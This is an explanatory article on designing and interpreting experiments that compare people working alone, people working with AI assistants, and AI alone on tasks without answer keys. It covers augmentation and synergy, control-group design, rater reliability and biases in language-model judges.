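# When a Person With an AI Assistant Judges Better or Worse Than a Person Alone

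## What is compared, and on what kind of task

People increasingly use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to help with professional work such as writing analyses, evaluating proposals, weighing uncertain cases and choosing between defensible options. Researchers run controlled experiments to find out whether this help improves the work. Some people do a task with an assistant, meaning a language model they consult or work with during the task, and others do the same task without one. In some experiments the model also does the task alone. When a person and an assistant produce one joint answer, they are called a human-AI team.

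A maker of kitchen appliances is considering whether to start selling in Brazil. An analyst has a folder of market figures and a day to write a two-page memo recommending whether to enter the market. She could write it alone, or her manager could give the folder to an AI assistant and use its memo unchanged. The analyst could also work with the assistant, asking it for competitors she has missed, having it draft the section on tariffs, cutting half of that draft and signing the final memo. A panel of experienced managers then scores the three memos without knowing who wrote which. Before reporting that the assistant helped, a researcher has to decide what makes one memo better than another when there is no known correct answer, and whether to compare the joint memo with the analyst's own or with the assistant's.

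### Why a task may have no right answer

*Matching or Crashing?* (2015), a study of teams of online workers, uses two terms from research on teams to separate "intellective" tasks, which have a correct answer, from "judgmental" tasks, which have no demonstrably correct answer. "Judgmental" is too broad a label for scoring answers. The Brazil memo lacks an answer key for three different reasons, and "better" means something different for each.

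Many different memos can be acceptable answers to the same task, and some are better than others. Competent readers judge a memo by whether the writer used the figures soundly, noticed the serious risks and drew a conclusion that follows, but they can differ in their judgments. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested AI models on business-school cases. Three people with experience of grading such cases each wrote a checklist and then scored the same AI answers, and they did not agree on a single score. Quality is still not just a matter of taste, since all three would presumably fail a memo that got the size of the market wrong by a factor of ten. But such disagreement limits how fine a difference one reader can detect. If two graders of the same memo routinely differ by two points, one grader's half-point preference is very weak evidence that one memo is better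 than another.

The memo also contains a forecast. In three years the company may know whether Brazil made money, though if it stays out, it will never learn how entry would have gone. Even a known outcome would not settle which memo was better. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) explains that a choice should be judged by whether it was the best one given the information at the time. For example, someone who reads a forecast of likely rain and takes an umbrella has not made a mistake if the day stays dry.

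Their formal version has four parts: an uncertain state of the world, a signal that carries information about it, a set of possible actions, and a rule that scores each action in each state. The best action is the one with the highest expected score, given the beliefs that the signal supports. Suppose the folder supports a 40 percent chance of success in Brazil, success is worth 10 million dollars, and failure costs 5 million. Entering is then worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 million on average, while staying out is worth nothing. Entering is the right recommendation, even though it is more likely to fail than to succeed. A panel that marks down every failed entry will therefore penalize the right recommendation 60 percent of the time. Luck mostly averages out over hundreds of forecasts, so later events can be used to judge a long series of predictions but are of little use for judging one memo.

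Hullman and colleagues add that participants must know the scoring rule, a condition experimenters often miss. If one analyst believes the company mainly wants to avoid losses and another believes it wants growth, they are solving different problems, and their scores reflect their guesses about the goal as well as their skill. Of the 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions that Hullman and colleagues examined, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 had at least one version of the experiment that gave participants enough information to work out the best choice.

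Finally, the choice may depend on assumptions or values about which informed people disagree. Two directors who accept every figure in the folder and the same 40 percent can still disagree because one cares more about jobs at the home factory. Differing assumptions can also lead people to different answers to a factual question. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) discusses a case from social science in which many research teams estimated whether immigration reduces support for social policy. A reanalysis found that the researchers' prior beliefs were a major source of the differences between their estimates.

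The difficulty goes deeper with values, because more data would not remove it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Two advisers can recommend family time for different reasons, one because being present matters and the other because declining now leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later. The same reason can also support opposite choices, since an adviser who puts the children first may recommend the promotion because the money will support them. Clean cases are also scarce. Of the 200 dilemmas the study began with, only 18 passed all its filters, which included a requirement that two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, identify the same pair of opposed values and find room for reasonable disagreement.

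On such a task, a judge can fairly assess whether the facts are right, whether the main considerations on each side appear, and whether the conclusion follows from the writer's stated priorities. An answer is not better because it is closer to what most people chose, and still less because it is closer to what the assistant chose. A judge can also ask whether the choice suits the person who has to live with it. Park and colleagues did something similar by measuring each participant's values with a questionnaire and defining the matching advice separately for each person. They did not treat the result as a prediction of what the person would do, since one value can motivate different actions.

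People can disagree without having different values. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes doctors who give identical patients different diagnoses, and judges who decide differently in the morning and in the afternoon, though their values haven't changed in between. If the managers on the panel would score the same memo differently next week, part of their disagreement is mere variability, and an assistant that reduced it would do some good. But if they disagree because they want different things for the company, an assistant that made them agree might do harm.

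Most real assignments mix these kinds of task. The Brazil memo can be well argued and suit a cautious board but rest on a poor forecast, so a claim that the assistant made it "better" is incomplete unless we know whether the panel scored the argument, the forecast or the fit with the board.

### Better than whom

Suppose the panel scores many such memos from 0 to 10. Analysts working alone average 5.0, the assistant alone averages 6.5, and analysts working with the assistant average 6.0. (The numbers are invented.) Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, supply the terms for two different comparisons:

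- Augmentation is the team's score minus the score of the person alone: 6.0 − 5.0 = 1.0.
- Synergy is the team's score minus the score of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher: 6.0 − 6.5 = −0.5.

The analysts' memos scored a full point higher with the assistant's help, but they would have scored another half point higher if the AI had worked alone. This pattern is common. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled experiments with generative AI and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Experimenters can't detect that loss unless they also score the AI alone, and only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects in that collection came with such a score.

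Which comparison matters depends on what the company is free to do. If it can simply adopt the assistant's memo, synergy is the relevant figure, because involving the analyst adds a day's salary and lowers the score by half a point. Often it can't, and Vaccaro and colleagues point to settings where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, and to cases where the AI does not share human values. A director who has to vote on the Brazil plan and answer to shareholders for her vote cannot have a language model vote for her. She therefore cannot choose the assistant's 6.5, and the useful question is whether she judges better with the assistant than without it. Vaccaro and colleagues also mention rare but very damaging errors as a reason to keep a person involved, since a team with a slightly lower average may still be preferable if the person catches those errors.

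The 6.5 is of some use even to the director, because it shows that the analysts' changes to the assistant's work lowered its quality on average, which is a reason to look at how they divide the work. The comparison is shakier for a choice that depends on personal values, because it requires scoring the AI alone on a scale that everyone accepts. It is hard to say what a score of 6.5 would mean for an assistant's judgment about whether somebody else should take a promotion.

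### How an experiment isolates the assistant's effect

In random assignment, chance decides who works with the assistant and who joins the control group, which does the same task without it. If the company let its analysts choose instead, the keenest or most hurried might use the assistant more often, and their memos would differ from the others for reasons unrelated to it. With enough participants, random assignment spreads skill, motivation and experience about evenly across both groups, so a difference in average score too large to be due to chance is the effect of the assistant.

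In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired each participant with either another participant or an AI agent and gave each pair 40 minutes to produce advertisements. Participants learned only afterwards which kind of partner they had. Comparing the two groups shows how working with an AI differs from working with another person, but not how people would have done alone.

A gain of 1.0 panel points is hard to interpret for someone who does not know the panel. Researchers therefore convert it into an effect size by dividing the difference between the two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. If the memos' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the analysts' gain of 1.0 becomes an effect size of 0.5. Vaccaro and colleagues use Hedges' g, a version that also corrects for the tendency of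 small samples to overstate the effect. With twenty people in each group, the correction reduces the effect size by about 2 percent. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

These labels call for some caution because they depend on how much the participants differ from one another. Had the standard deviation been 1 point, the same gain would have come out as 1.0 and been labelled "large". Putting speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale also does not make them equally valuable in practice, as Vaccaro and colleagues warn in their 2026 analysis.

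Experiments also differ in what the participant produces. In a decision task, the participant picks from a fixed set of options, such as "enter" or "stay out". In a creation task, the participant produces an open response, such as the memo itself. This distinction is separate from whether the task has a right answer, since the promotion dilemma is a decision task without an answer key, while a mathematical proof is a creation task whose result can be checked. The type of task affects how people can use an assistant's output. An analyst can only accept or reject a recommendation to stay out, but can keep two paragraphs of a draft and rewrite the rest. Most of the older evidence comes from decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues gathered 370 effect sizes from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, of which 34 concerned creation tasks.

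### The pull of the answer key

Much of the evidence on how people use advice comes from tasks with known answers. *A Matter of Perspective(s)* (Aoyagui, Stemmler and colleagues, 2025) describes decisions with one correct outcome as the predominant concern of research on human-AI decision-making. The terms "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" also depend on such outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. It sets out eight possible cases, according to whether the person's first answer, the advice and the final answer are each right or wrong. If the analyst begins with "stay out", reads the assistant's argument for entry and changes her mind, researchers can record that she deferred to the assistant. Without an answer key, though,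 they can't assign her case to any of the eight or judge whether she should have deferred.

Experimenters have a good practical reason to prefer tasks with a known answer, since it settles the scoring. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) acknowledges that problem-solving in decision-making is often open-ended, but narrows its tasks until each has a single best solution, to avoid subjective judgment in the scoring. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) still measures appropriate reliance by whether the participant's final decision was correct.

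Such experiments can show how readily people move toward advice and whether they notice when it is bad, but they are a weaker guide to the Brazil memo. When one answer is correct, always following a more accurate adviser is a good policy, and departing from it is justified only if that improves accuracy. The analyst, by contrast, can reject the assistant's conclusion, keep its list of competitors and write a better memo as a result. Counting accepted and rejected advice would miss that improvement. The participants are also often unlike the analyst. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were lay people or online crowd workers, who have little of an experienced analyst's knowledge of her industry.

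*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) used a data-analysis exercise from a real job assessment, chosen because its answers were hard to verify. The researchers expected human judgment to matter most on such work. Participants spent 30 minutes on the exercise with an AI, then did two shorter exercises without one that directly tested whether they could repair a flawed plan or result.

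## Choosing the groups to compare

Suppose the appliance company hires a researcher to find out whether its analysts should write their market-entry memos with an assistant. Before recruiting anyone, she has to choose who will work without it and under what conditions.

### Different people, or the same people twice

If different analysts work in each group, no one can carry what she learned from the assistant into an unassisted memo. But the comparison is noisier, because some analysts write better than others and chance won't divide them evenly between the groups. With 25 analysts per group and a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between the group averages has a standard error (its typical error from chance) of 0.57 points. At the usual 5 percent significance threshold, the researcher would miss a true gain of 1 point more than half the time.

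The researcher could instead have 25 analysts each write one memo with the assistant and one without, so that differences in skill largely cancel out. If an analyst's two scores correlate at 0.7, the standard error falls to 0.31 with half as many people. But an analyst can't write the Brazil memo twice, because she would already know the market the second time. The researcher therefore needs another country of similar difficulty, and has to randomize the order of both the countries and the conditions.

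For short decisions, a quicker method is to compare each person's answers before and after they see an AI's advice, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) did. This shows who changed their mind, but a second look at the problem might have improved the final answer even without the AI.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. In 124 of them, each person stayed in one condition, and in 65, people switched between conditions. Another 52 trials randomized single decisions, and 21 compared answers before and after advice. The choice of design may affect the result, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that augmentation differed significantly between experimental designs.

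*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises planning for an effect size of 0.3 to 0.4 and using a significance threshold of 0.5 percent rather than 5 percent. At that threshold, an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 requires about 300 people in each of two separate groups.

### Time and tools

Giving both groups equal time suits a company that wants to know what analysts can produce in a day. Letting analysts take as long as they need is closer to ordinary work, and it can reveal time savings that equal time hides, since assisted analysts may need only three hours to write memos of the same quality. The guidelines recommend logging active time and reporting results both with and without an adjustment for it. The adjusted results need careful interpretation because the assistant changes how long people work, so analysts in the two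 groups who worked equally long may differ in other ways. The best compromise seems to be to set the same generous time limit for both groups and record how long each person works.

The control group's tools matter at least as much. In *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025), the control group wrote without outside help, while the other group could use ChatGPT 3.5. A gain measured this way includes whatever a search engine would have contributed. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the 2024 article by Vaccaro and colleagues, one referee remarked that Google and Word also make people perform better than they would alone. The referee suggested the word "augmentation", because "synergy" implies that both partners benefit.

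*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) gave its control group Google search with the AI features switched off, and gave the assisted group GPT-4.5 but no search engine. The experimenters accepted some loss of realism to separate the two kinds of help, since students normally have both. The company instead needs to compare analysts who have their usual tools with analysts who have those tools plus the assistant. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) took this approach in an experiment on managing stock. People working alone, the language model working alone, and people working with the model all received recommendations from the same conventional optimization software.

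Differences in screen layout between groups can affect the results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants solved fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which was removed for a final test. In the second experiment, the researchers also gave the control group a sidebar, containing solutions they had already seen, so that an unfamiliar screen could not explain the results.

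### Adding the AI alone, or a second person

The AI-alone score needed to test for synergy is easy to get. The researcher runs the assistant on the folder and mixes its memos in with the others the panel scores. Deciding whose prompts to use is harder. A prompt that a specialist has tested and refined shows what the company could get by automating the job. The analysts' own opening prompts, with the first reply left unedited, show what would happen if the analysts accepted what they got. A careless one-line prompt makes the AI look weak and the team look strong by comparison. She should therefore choose the prompts before she sees any scores, give the AI the same folder and tools as the assisted analysts, and run it many times, because a single output may be unusually good or bad.

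"The person alone" also needs a definition. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) usually used the most common answer of three raters as the human result. That combined answer will often be better than a typical rater's, so it is harder for a human-AI team to beat, but it also takes three people's time.

A group in which each person works with another human, as in Ju and Aral's experiment, shows how much of the assistant's benefit comes from having any partner. If the company also ran that group, and analysts scored 5.0 alone, 5.8 with a colleague and 6.0 with the assistant, most of the gain would come from having a partner. The company might still prefer the assistant, because a colleague costs another day's salary.

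### Hotel reviews and bird images

Two experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, show how far augmentation and synergy can diverge. In one, online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the other, they identified birds in photographs. Both tasks have right answers, so the scores are simply percentages correct. Vaccaro and colleagues report these figures:

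| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation (points) | Synergy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 69 − 55 = 14 | 69 − 73 = −4 |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | 90 − 81 = 9 | 90 − 81 = 9 |

The hotel task has the larger augmentation, but the AI would have done better there without the person. On the bird task, people were more accurate than the AI, so both measures compare the team with people alone and give the same result. Someone who knew only that AI help raised accuracy by 14 points on the hotel task and 9 on the bird task would wrongly conclude that the hotel task was better suited to a team.

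The groups were made up of different people, about 25 in each, and each person judged 30 items. The "AI" was a mock-up whose answers the researchers had fixed in advance. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only 3 of 10 from two difficult types, or 73 percent overall, though participants were told it was 90 percent accurate. The team scores in the table come from people who also saw a warning about the AI's accuracy on the difficult types. People who saw the AI's answers without the warning did not score significantly higher overall than people working alone on either task. The benefit therefore came from AI advice combined with information about where it fails, which a real assistant seldom supplies. In a third task, sorting satellite images, people alone already scored about 90 percent, and the AI's answers made no significant difference with or without the warning.

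### Why the better of the two is a hard baseline

Synergy is hard to demonstrate partly for a statistical reason. Suppose that analysts alone and the assistant alone both have a true average score of 6.0. Each measured average will be slightly above or below that, and the researcher uses the higher one as her baseline. Her baseline will therefore tend to be above 6.0, which makes it harder for analysts working with the assistant to beat.

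If both averages have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error s, the expected gap between them is 2s/√π, or about 1.13s. The higher average lies half that gap above their midpoint, so this bias puts the baseline about 0.56s above the truth on average. With 25 memos per group and a standard deviation of 2 points, s is 0.4 and the bias is 0.23 points. A team whose true average is also exactly 6.0 would show an average synergy of −0.23, even though working together had done no harm.

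The bias shrinks quickly as the true gap between the two sources grows. If the gap is 2s, the excess is only about 0.05s, so it hardly matters for the hotel reviews, where the person and the AI were 18 points apart. It matters most when the scores are close, as in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, where human committees scored 62.5 percent and the AI 65.3 percent. Running the AI hundreds of times helps somewhat. If its score is known almost exactly, the excess falls from 0.56s to 0.40s, where s is now the error in the human score alone. The researcher can remove the bias by using half the tasks to decide which source is stronger and the other half to compare that source with the team.

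The bias works against the team, so it cannot explain a positive result. In the inventory experiment, the team averaged 0.5338 on the study's performance measure and the better of the two alternatives averaged 0.4842, a gain of about 10 percent. The researchers repeatedly resampled their participants and found that chance was very unlikely to explain the gain (p = 0.0001).

Some researchers apply the baseline to each participant separately, as *Beyond Accuracy* did. This gives a higher baseline even without measurement error. If half the analysts deserve a 4, half deserve an 8, and the AI deserves a 6.5, the analysts average 6.0 and the group baseline is the AI's 6.5. Taking the better of the analyst and the AI in each case gives 6.5 for the weak analysts and 8 for the strong ones, an average of 7.25. A team average of 7.0 therefore counts as synergy against the group baseline but as a loss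 against the individual one.

### Decisions whose alternatives nobody sees

A panel can score a memo that the company never used, but nobody can observe the results of an option that was rejected. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compare a human alone, a human with AI and an AI alone despite this limitation.

They applied it to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person without a deposit or demands cash bail. A scoring formula, not a language model, estimated the risk that the person would miss a court date or commit a new crime, and recommended one of these options. The experimenters randomized only whether the judge saw the recommendation. They could also calculate it for cases in which the judge didn't see it, so they knew what the formula would have recommended in every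 case, even though the judge made all the decisions.

The judge can err by releasing someone who then misbehaves or by demanding bail from someone who would have behaved. Court records do not reveal the second kind of error. Random assignment partly solves this problem because people who would behave if released are about equally common in both groups, so each additional one the judge releases means one fewer needless demand for bail.

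Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 1,000 cases. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 600 people who behave and 150 who do not. With it, the judge releases 620 who behave and 155 who do not. The judge therefore imposes needless bail on 20 fewer people and makes 5 more mistaken releases, which is 15 fewer errors overall, although nobody knows the total in either group. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each error is. If a mistaken release is four times as bad as a needless bail, the two changes cancel out. Researchers can use the method to report the range of relative weights for which each arrangement is better, leaving the value judgment to the reader.

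The formula alone is harder to assess, since it never made the decisions. The outcome is on record when the formula recommended bail and the judge released the person, but it is unknown when the formula recommended release and the judge demanded bail. This second situation arose in 9.4 percent of the cases in which the judge had not seen the recommendation. The formula's result is the best possible if all these people would have behaved, and the worst possible if none would have. The experiment can therefore only place the formula's performance within a range, which narrows as the judge and the formula agree more often.

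In interim data on 1,891 cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The formula alone did worse than the judge, mainly because it would have led to unnecessary bail more often. A large language model deciding in the judge's place also did worse.

The company could use the same approach for a long series of enter-or-stay-out decisions if it had an agreed definition of success and a record of what the assistant recommended each time.

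### When people use the assistant repeatedly

Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that a recommendation in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in later ones, but this assumption may fail once people get used to the advice. Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects that a single "effect of assistance" can mix together. In a hypothetical study, each analyst writes twenty memos and the panel scores the twentieth. Analysts who never had the assistant average 5.0.

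- The global effect compares having the assistant for all twenty memos with never having it. If the constant users average 5.8, it is 0.8.
- The immediate effect compares getting the assistant for the first time on the twentieth memo with never having it. If these newcomers average 6.2, it is 1.2.
- The habituation effect compares the constant users with the newcomers: 5.8 − 6.2 = −0.4.
- The skilling effect compares people who lose the assistant just before the twentieth memo with people who never had it. If they average 4.7, it is −0.3.

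The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In this example, an experiment on first-time users would measure a gain of 1.2 points, while a company that adopted the assistant permanently would gain 0.8.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to measure all four. Some people always have the algorithm, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered times. If only the global effect matters, it is more efficient to keep each person in one condition throughout.

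Randomizing AI help decision by decision can give misleading results, because each person keeps switching between assisted and unassisted cases and never fully gets used to either. Suppose constant exposure makes people 20 percentage points more likely to follow an algorithm that is right 80 percent of the time. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, a long experiment that assists a random half of the decisions would understate the accuracy gain by 6 points. Their design avoids this bias but gives noisier estimates, and in their simulations of this case it was more accurate only with about 175 or more participants. The median trial in their review had 89 participants, and only 51 of the 274 trials examined whether effects changed with exposure or persisted after the help ended.

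Their formal results cover fixed algorithms that recommend a single action. Language models write free text in response to each user's prompts and may adapt to information about the user, so the calculations do not apply to them directly, though the four distinctions do. Experimenters can at least keep the assistant itself constant, as the researchers in the programming study did by fixing the model version and turning off ChatGPT's memory.

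### How a comparison goes wrong

People in the control group may secretly use AI. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that 31 percent of the control group left the experiment's page during the task. Six percent of the control group showed direct signs of AI use, and another 7 percent had sudden jumps in word count that suggested it. In the assisted group, 84 percent used the assistant. The experiment therefore compared 84 percent use with about 13 percent, which probably made the measured benefit smaller than the effect of using AI. If the assisted group scored 0.5 points higher, dividing by the difference in use, 0.71, would put that effect at about 0.7 points. This calculation assumes that access to the assistant affects scores only through its use.

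Cheating of this kind may be less common elsewhere. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) supports the claim in its title, but also found that researchers routinely approve such submissions. People are presumably more tempted to cheat on writing tasks than on short questionnaires. In the "lazy thinkers" experiment, the researchers watched participants through cameras and shared screens. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety tests, warns of two ways participants can get AI help that are easier to overlook. Search engines now show AI-written answers, and participants in longer studies can consult a chatbot at home.

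When the same people work in both conditions, they can carry what they learn from one to the other. An analyst who has watched the assistant list currency risks may remember to include them in her next memo, which she writes alone. Researchers can look for this effect by checking whether unassisted memos score differently when written first or second. If they do, the researcher can compare only each person's first memo, but this discards half the data. Longer use of the assistant might also weaken unaided performance, which would exaggerate the assistant's benefit.

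Dropout shows up as unequal completion rates. Suppose everyone in the assisted group finishes but a fifth of the controls quit. If the full control group would have averaged 5.0 and the quitters 4.0, the remaining controls average 5.25, and a true gain of 1.0 is measured as 0.75. Removing careless participants afterwards can cause a similar distortion. In the hotel experiment, someone who clicked on every AI suggestion would have scored 73 percent and looked diligent, while an equally careless control would have scored about 50. A rule that excludes low scorers would then remove mostly controls.

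When participants choose their own group, the groups often differ in experience or skill from the start, so the researcher should measure experience and skill before the task begins. Even after random assignment, the same problem can arise if she compares heavy users with light users within the assisted group, because those participants chose how much to use the assistant.

An experiment can also include too few tasks to support a general claim. If 500 analysts all write about Brazil, the company learns a lot about how much the assistant helps with that memo but little about how much it would help with one on Mexico. Suppose the true gain averages 1 point across countries, with a standard deviation of 1. The assistant would then be useless or harmful for about one country in six, and an experiment on one of those countries would find no benefit however many analysts took part. Using sixteen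 countries would reduce the standard error from variation between countries to 0.25. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some experiments in their collection measured accuracy on as few as 15 items and others on as many as 500, and that their weighting of the results does not account for the difference. If leaving out a single task changes the result, the experiment may have too few tasks.

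## Scoring answers that have no answer key

The researcher has to score each memo the appliance company's analysts wrote. Graders can use a rubric, a list of criteria written before anyone has seen the memos. Experienced managers can score the memos without knowing which group wrote them (blind rating). Readers can compare two memos at a time and pick the better one. A language model can do any of these jobs. The company can also wait and check the memos against what happens in Brazil. Each method can raise or lower the measured benefit of the assistant for reasons unrelated to the quality of the memos.

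### What noisy raters do to an effect

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between memos, not from the quirks of whoever read them. The researcher can estimate it for a single rater by having two people score the same memos independently and correlating their scores. Averaging over more raters cancels some of the quirks. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

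R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

which is the Spearman-Brown formula. With r = 0.4, three raters reach 1.2/1.8 = 0.67 and six reach 0.8, but getting to 0.9 takes fourteen.

Noise in the ratings widens the spread of the scores without changing the expected gap between the two groups' averages, so it shrinks the effect size. The measured effect is the true effect times √R, where R is the reliability of the scores. A true effect of 0.5 standard deviations appears as about 0.32 with one rater and 0.41 with three, so two experiments on the same assistant can report different benefits just because one used more raters.

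The researcher needs about 157 analysts per group with one rater per memo, or 94 with three, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect at the 5 percent threshold. Using three raters requires about 250 more readings but 126 fewer analysts, each of whom needs a day to write a memo. She should also give every rater the same number of memos from each group, so that a harsh rater lowers both averages equally.

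A reliability of 0.4 may be optimistic. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), sixteen experts rated managerial advice, and the average correlation between any two experts' ratings was 0.158. If we treat that figure as the reliability of one rater, a panel of three would have a reliability of 0.36, and a panel of all sixteen would have 0.75.

Averaging scores also treats disagreement between raters as noise. When raters disagree because they want different things for the company, reporting their scores separately is better. For choices that depend mainly on values, an experimenter can instead randomize which option the assistant favours and measure how much that changes people's choices.

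### Panels, rubrics and pairs

A panel's scores can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalysed the scores that three experts and five crowd workers had given to 1,600 news summaries. On coherence, the experts' average had a reliability of 0.79 and the crowd workers' 0.83. Yet the two averages were almost uncorrelated (0.01 to 0.07) on all four qualities rated. The experts' scores distinguished between the 16 systems that had written the summaries, but the crowd workers' scores varied with the article being summarized and not with the system. A company that used such a crowd to compare assisted and unassisted memos might find no difference however good the assistant was.

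Some of the experts' agreement may be artificial, since they saw one another's first scores before giving their final ones. To check her own panel, the researcher can slip in a few pairs of memos with an obvious order, such as a good memo and a copy that gets the market size wrong by a factor of ten. If the panel can't rank those correctly, its agreement on the other memos is weak evidence that its scores are right.

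Rubrics leave raters less room to disagree. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of AI-written software specifications, breaks quality down into yes-or-no criteria, and two human reviewers agreed on 89.6 percent of 852 such judgments. But graders can credit only what the rubric's writer thought of. An analyst who discovers that the main Brazilian competitor is about to fail may get no credit for it, while a bland memo that covers every standard heading gets full marks. Asking graders for an overall score as well can help detect this problem. If the assisted memos score higher on the rubric but not overall, the assistant may mainly be helping people cover the rubric's items.

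Comparing memos two at a time removes the problem of harsh and lenient raters, and many people find "which is better?" easier to answer than "is this a 6 or a 7?" But fifty memos make 1,225 pairs, and a memo that wins 60 percent of its comparisons may be slightly or much better than the rest. Comparing a memo on Brazil with one on Mexico also makes little sense.

The order of presentation can also affect verdicts, at least when the judges are language models. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models compare pairs of news summaries in both orders. Swapping the order reversed up to 53 percent of the verdicts, depending on the model and the layout of the prompt, whereas choosing at random would reverse 50 percent. The pairs were hard to judge because the summaries were nearly equal in length and very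 similar in content, and the models had to pick a winner. Allowing them to answer "equal" and having them assess each criterion first reduced the inconsistency by 44 to 65 percent. The researcher can run the same check on people by showing some pairs in one order to half the readers and in the reverse order to the other half.

### Seventy research proposals

In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) applied several of these measures to the same set of research proposals. Thirty-five teams of undergraduate and graduate students wrote one-page proposals on assigned questions in machine learning and language processing, such as how to detect conflicting claims in biology papers. Some teams worked with generative AI (Chen and colleagues do not name the tool), and the others worked without it. Each team submitted a first version and a revision a week later, for a total of 70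 proposals, 36 from teams with AI and 34 from teams without.

Human reviewers and four language models scored every proposal from 1 to 5 on novelty, feasibility, detail and clarity, broad applicability, correctness and soundness, and overall quality. They also ranked the proposals that addressed the same question.

The human reviewers rated proposals from teams with AI only 0.04 points higher in overall quality than proposals from teams without it, an effect size of 0.08. The AI teams' proposals scored higher on correctness (+0.25) and novelty (+0.19) and lower on feasibility (−0.22), applicability (−0.16) and clarity (−0.11), but chance could explain all of these differences. Revision had a clearer effect, raising overall quality by 0.18 points on average. Teams with AI gained 0.13 points and teams without it gained 0.24, a difference too small to interpret.

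This is only weak evidence that the AI didn't help. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in overall quality runs from −0.31 to +0.40 points, and the upper end would be a substantial benefit of roughly 0.7 standard deviations. The two kinds of team worked on the same question in only 1 of 20 cases, so differences between the questions could have hidden an effect. The experiment also had no group of people working alone, so it measured neither augmentation nor synergy.

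The four model judges did not match the human panel in the same way:

| Judge | Average error (points) | Average lean (points) | Correlation with panel's scores | Pairs ranked as the panel ranked them | Same top proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer | 0.57 | – | 0.58 | 83% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | +0.23 | 0.42 | 81% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.74 | +0.03 | 0.39 | 68% | 50% |
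| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | −0.83 | 0.46 | 71% | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.58 | +0.34 | 0.28 | 60% | 30% |

Qwen's scores were about as close to the panel's as a single reviewer's were, but its rankings were not much better than guessing, which would get 50 percent of pairs right. Most proposals earned middling scores, so a judge that gave every proposal a 3.5 would have a small average error but couldn't tell good proposals from bad ones. Claude had the opposite problem, scoring nearly every proposal almost a point below the panel. That hardly matters when comparing groups, because a constant error cancels out. The human row slightly overstates how closely reviewers agree with the panel, because each reviewer's own scores are part of the panel average.

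GPT-4.1 looks like the best of the four, but its errors seem to have favoured proposals written with AI. It gave them an overall score 0.18 points higher than the others, an effect size of 0.52. An experimenter who relied on GPT-4.1 alone would have reported a medium-sized benefit where the human panel found almost none. GPT-4.1 and the panel differed most on broad applicability, where GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.35 points higher than the others and the panel scored them 0.16 lower. The evidence for this bias is only suggestive. On the average of all six scores, the gap between GPT-4.1 and the panel in how they rated AI-assisted proposals relative to the others narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059), and that test treated a team's first and revised versions as independent.

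### When a model can stand in for the panel

Model judges are cheap enough to score every answer several times, and in some fields they agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *SLR-Eval*, a single model judgment matched a human reviewer on 89.9 percent of criteria, and the two human reviewers matched each other at nearly the same rate. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a jury of models came closer to the original expert panels' scores than a second human panel did, though the second panel rescored only 30 cases.

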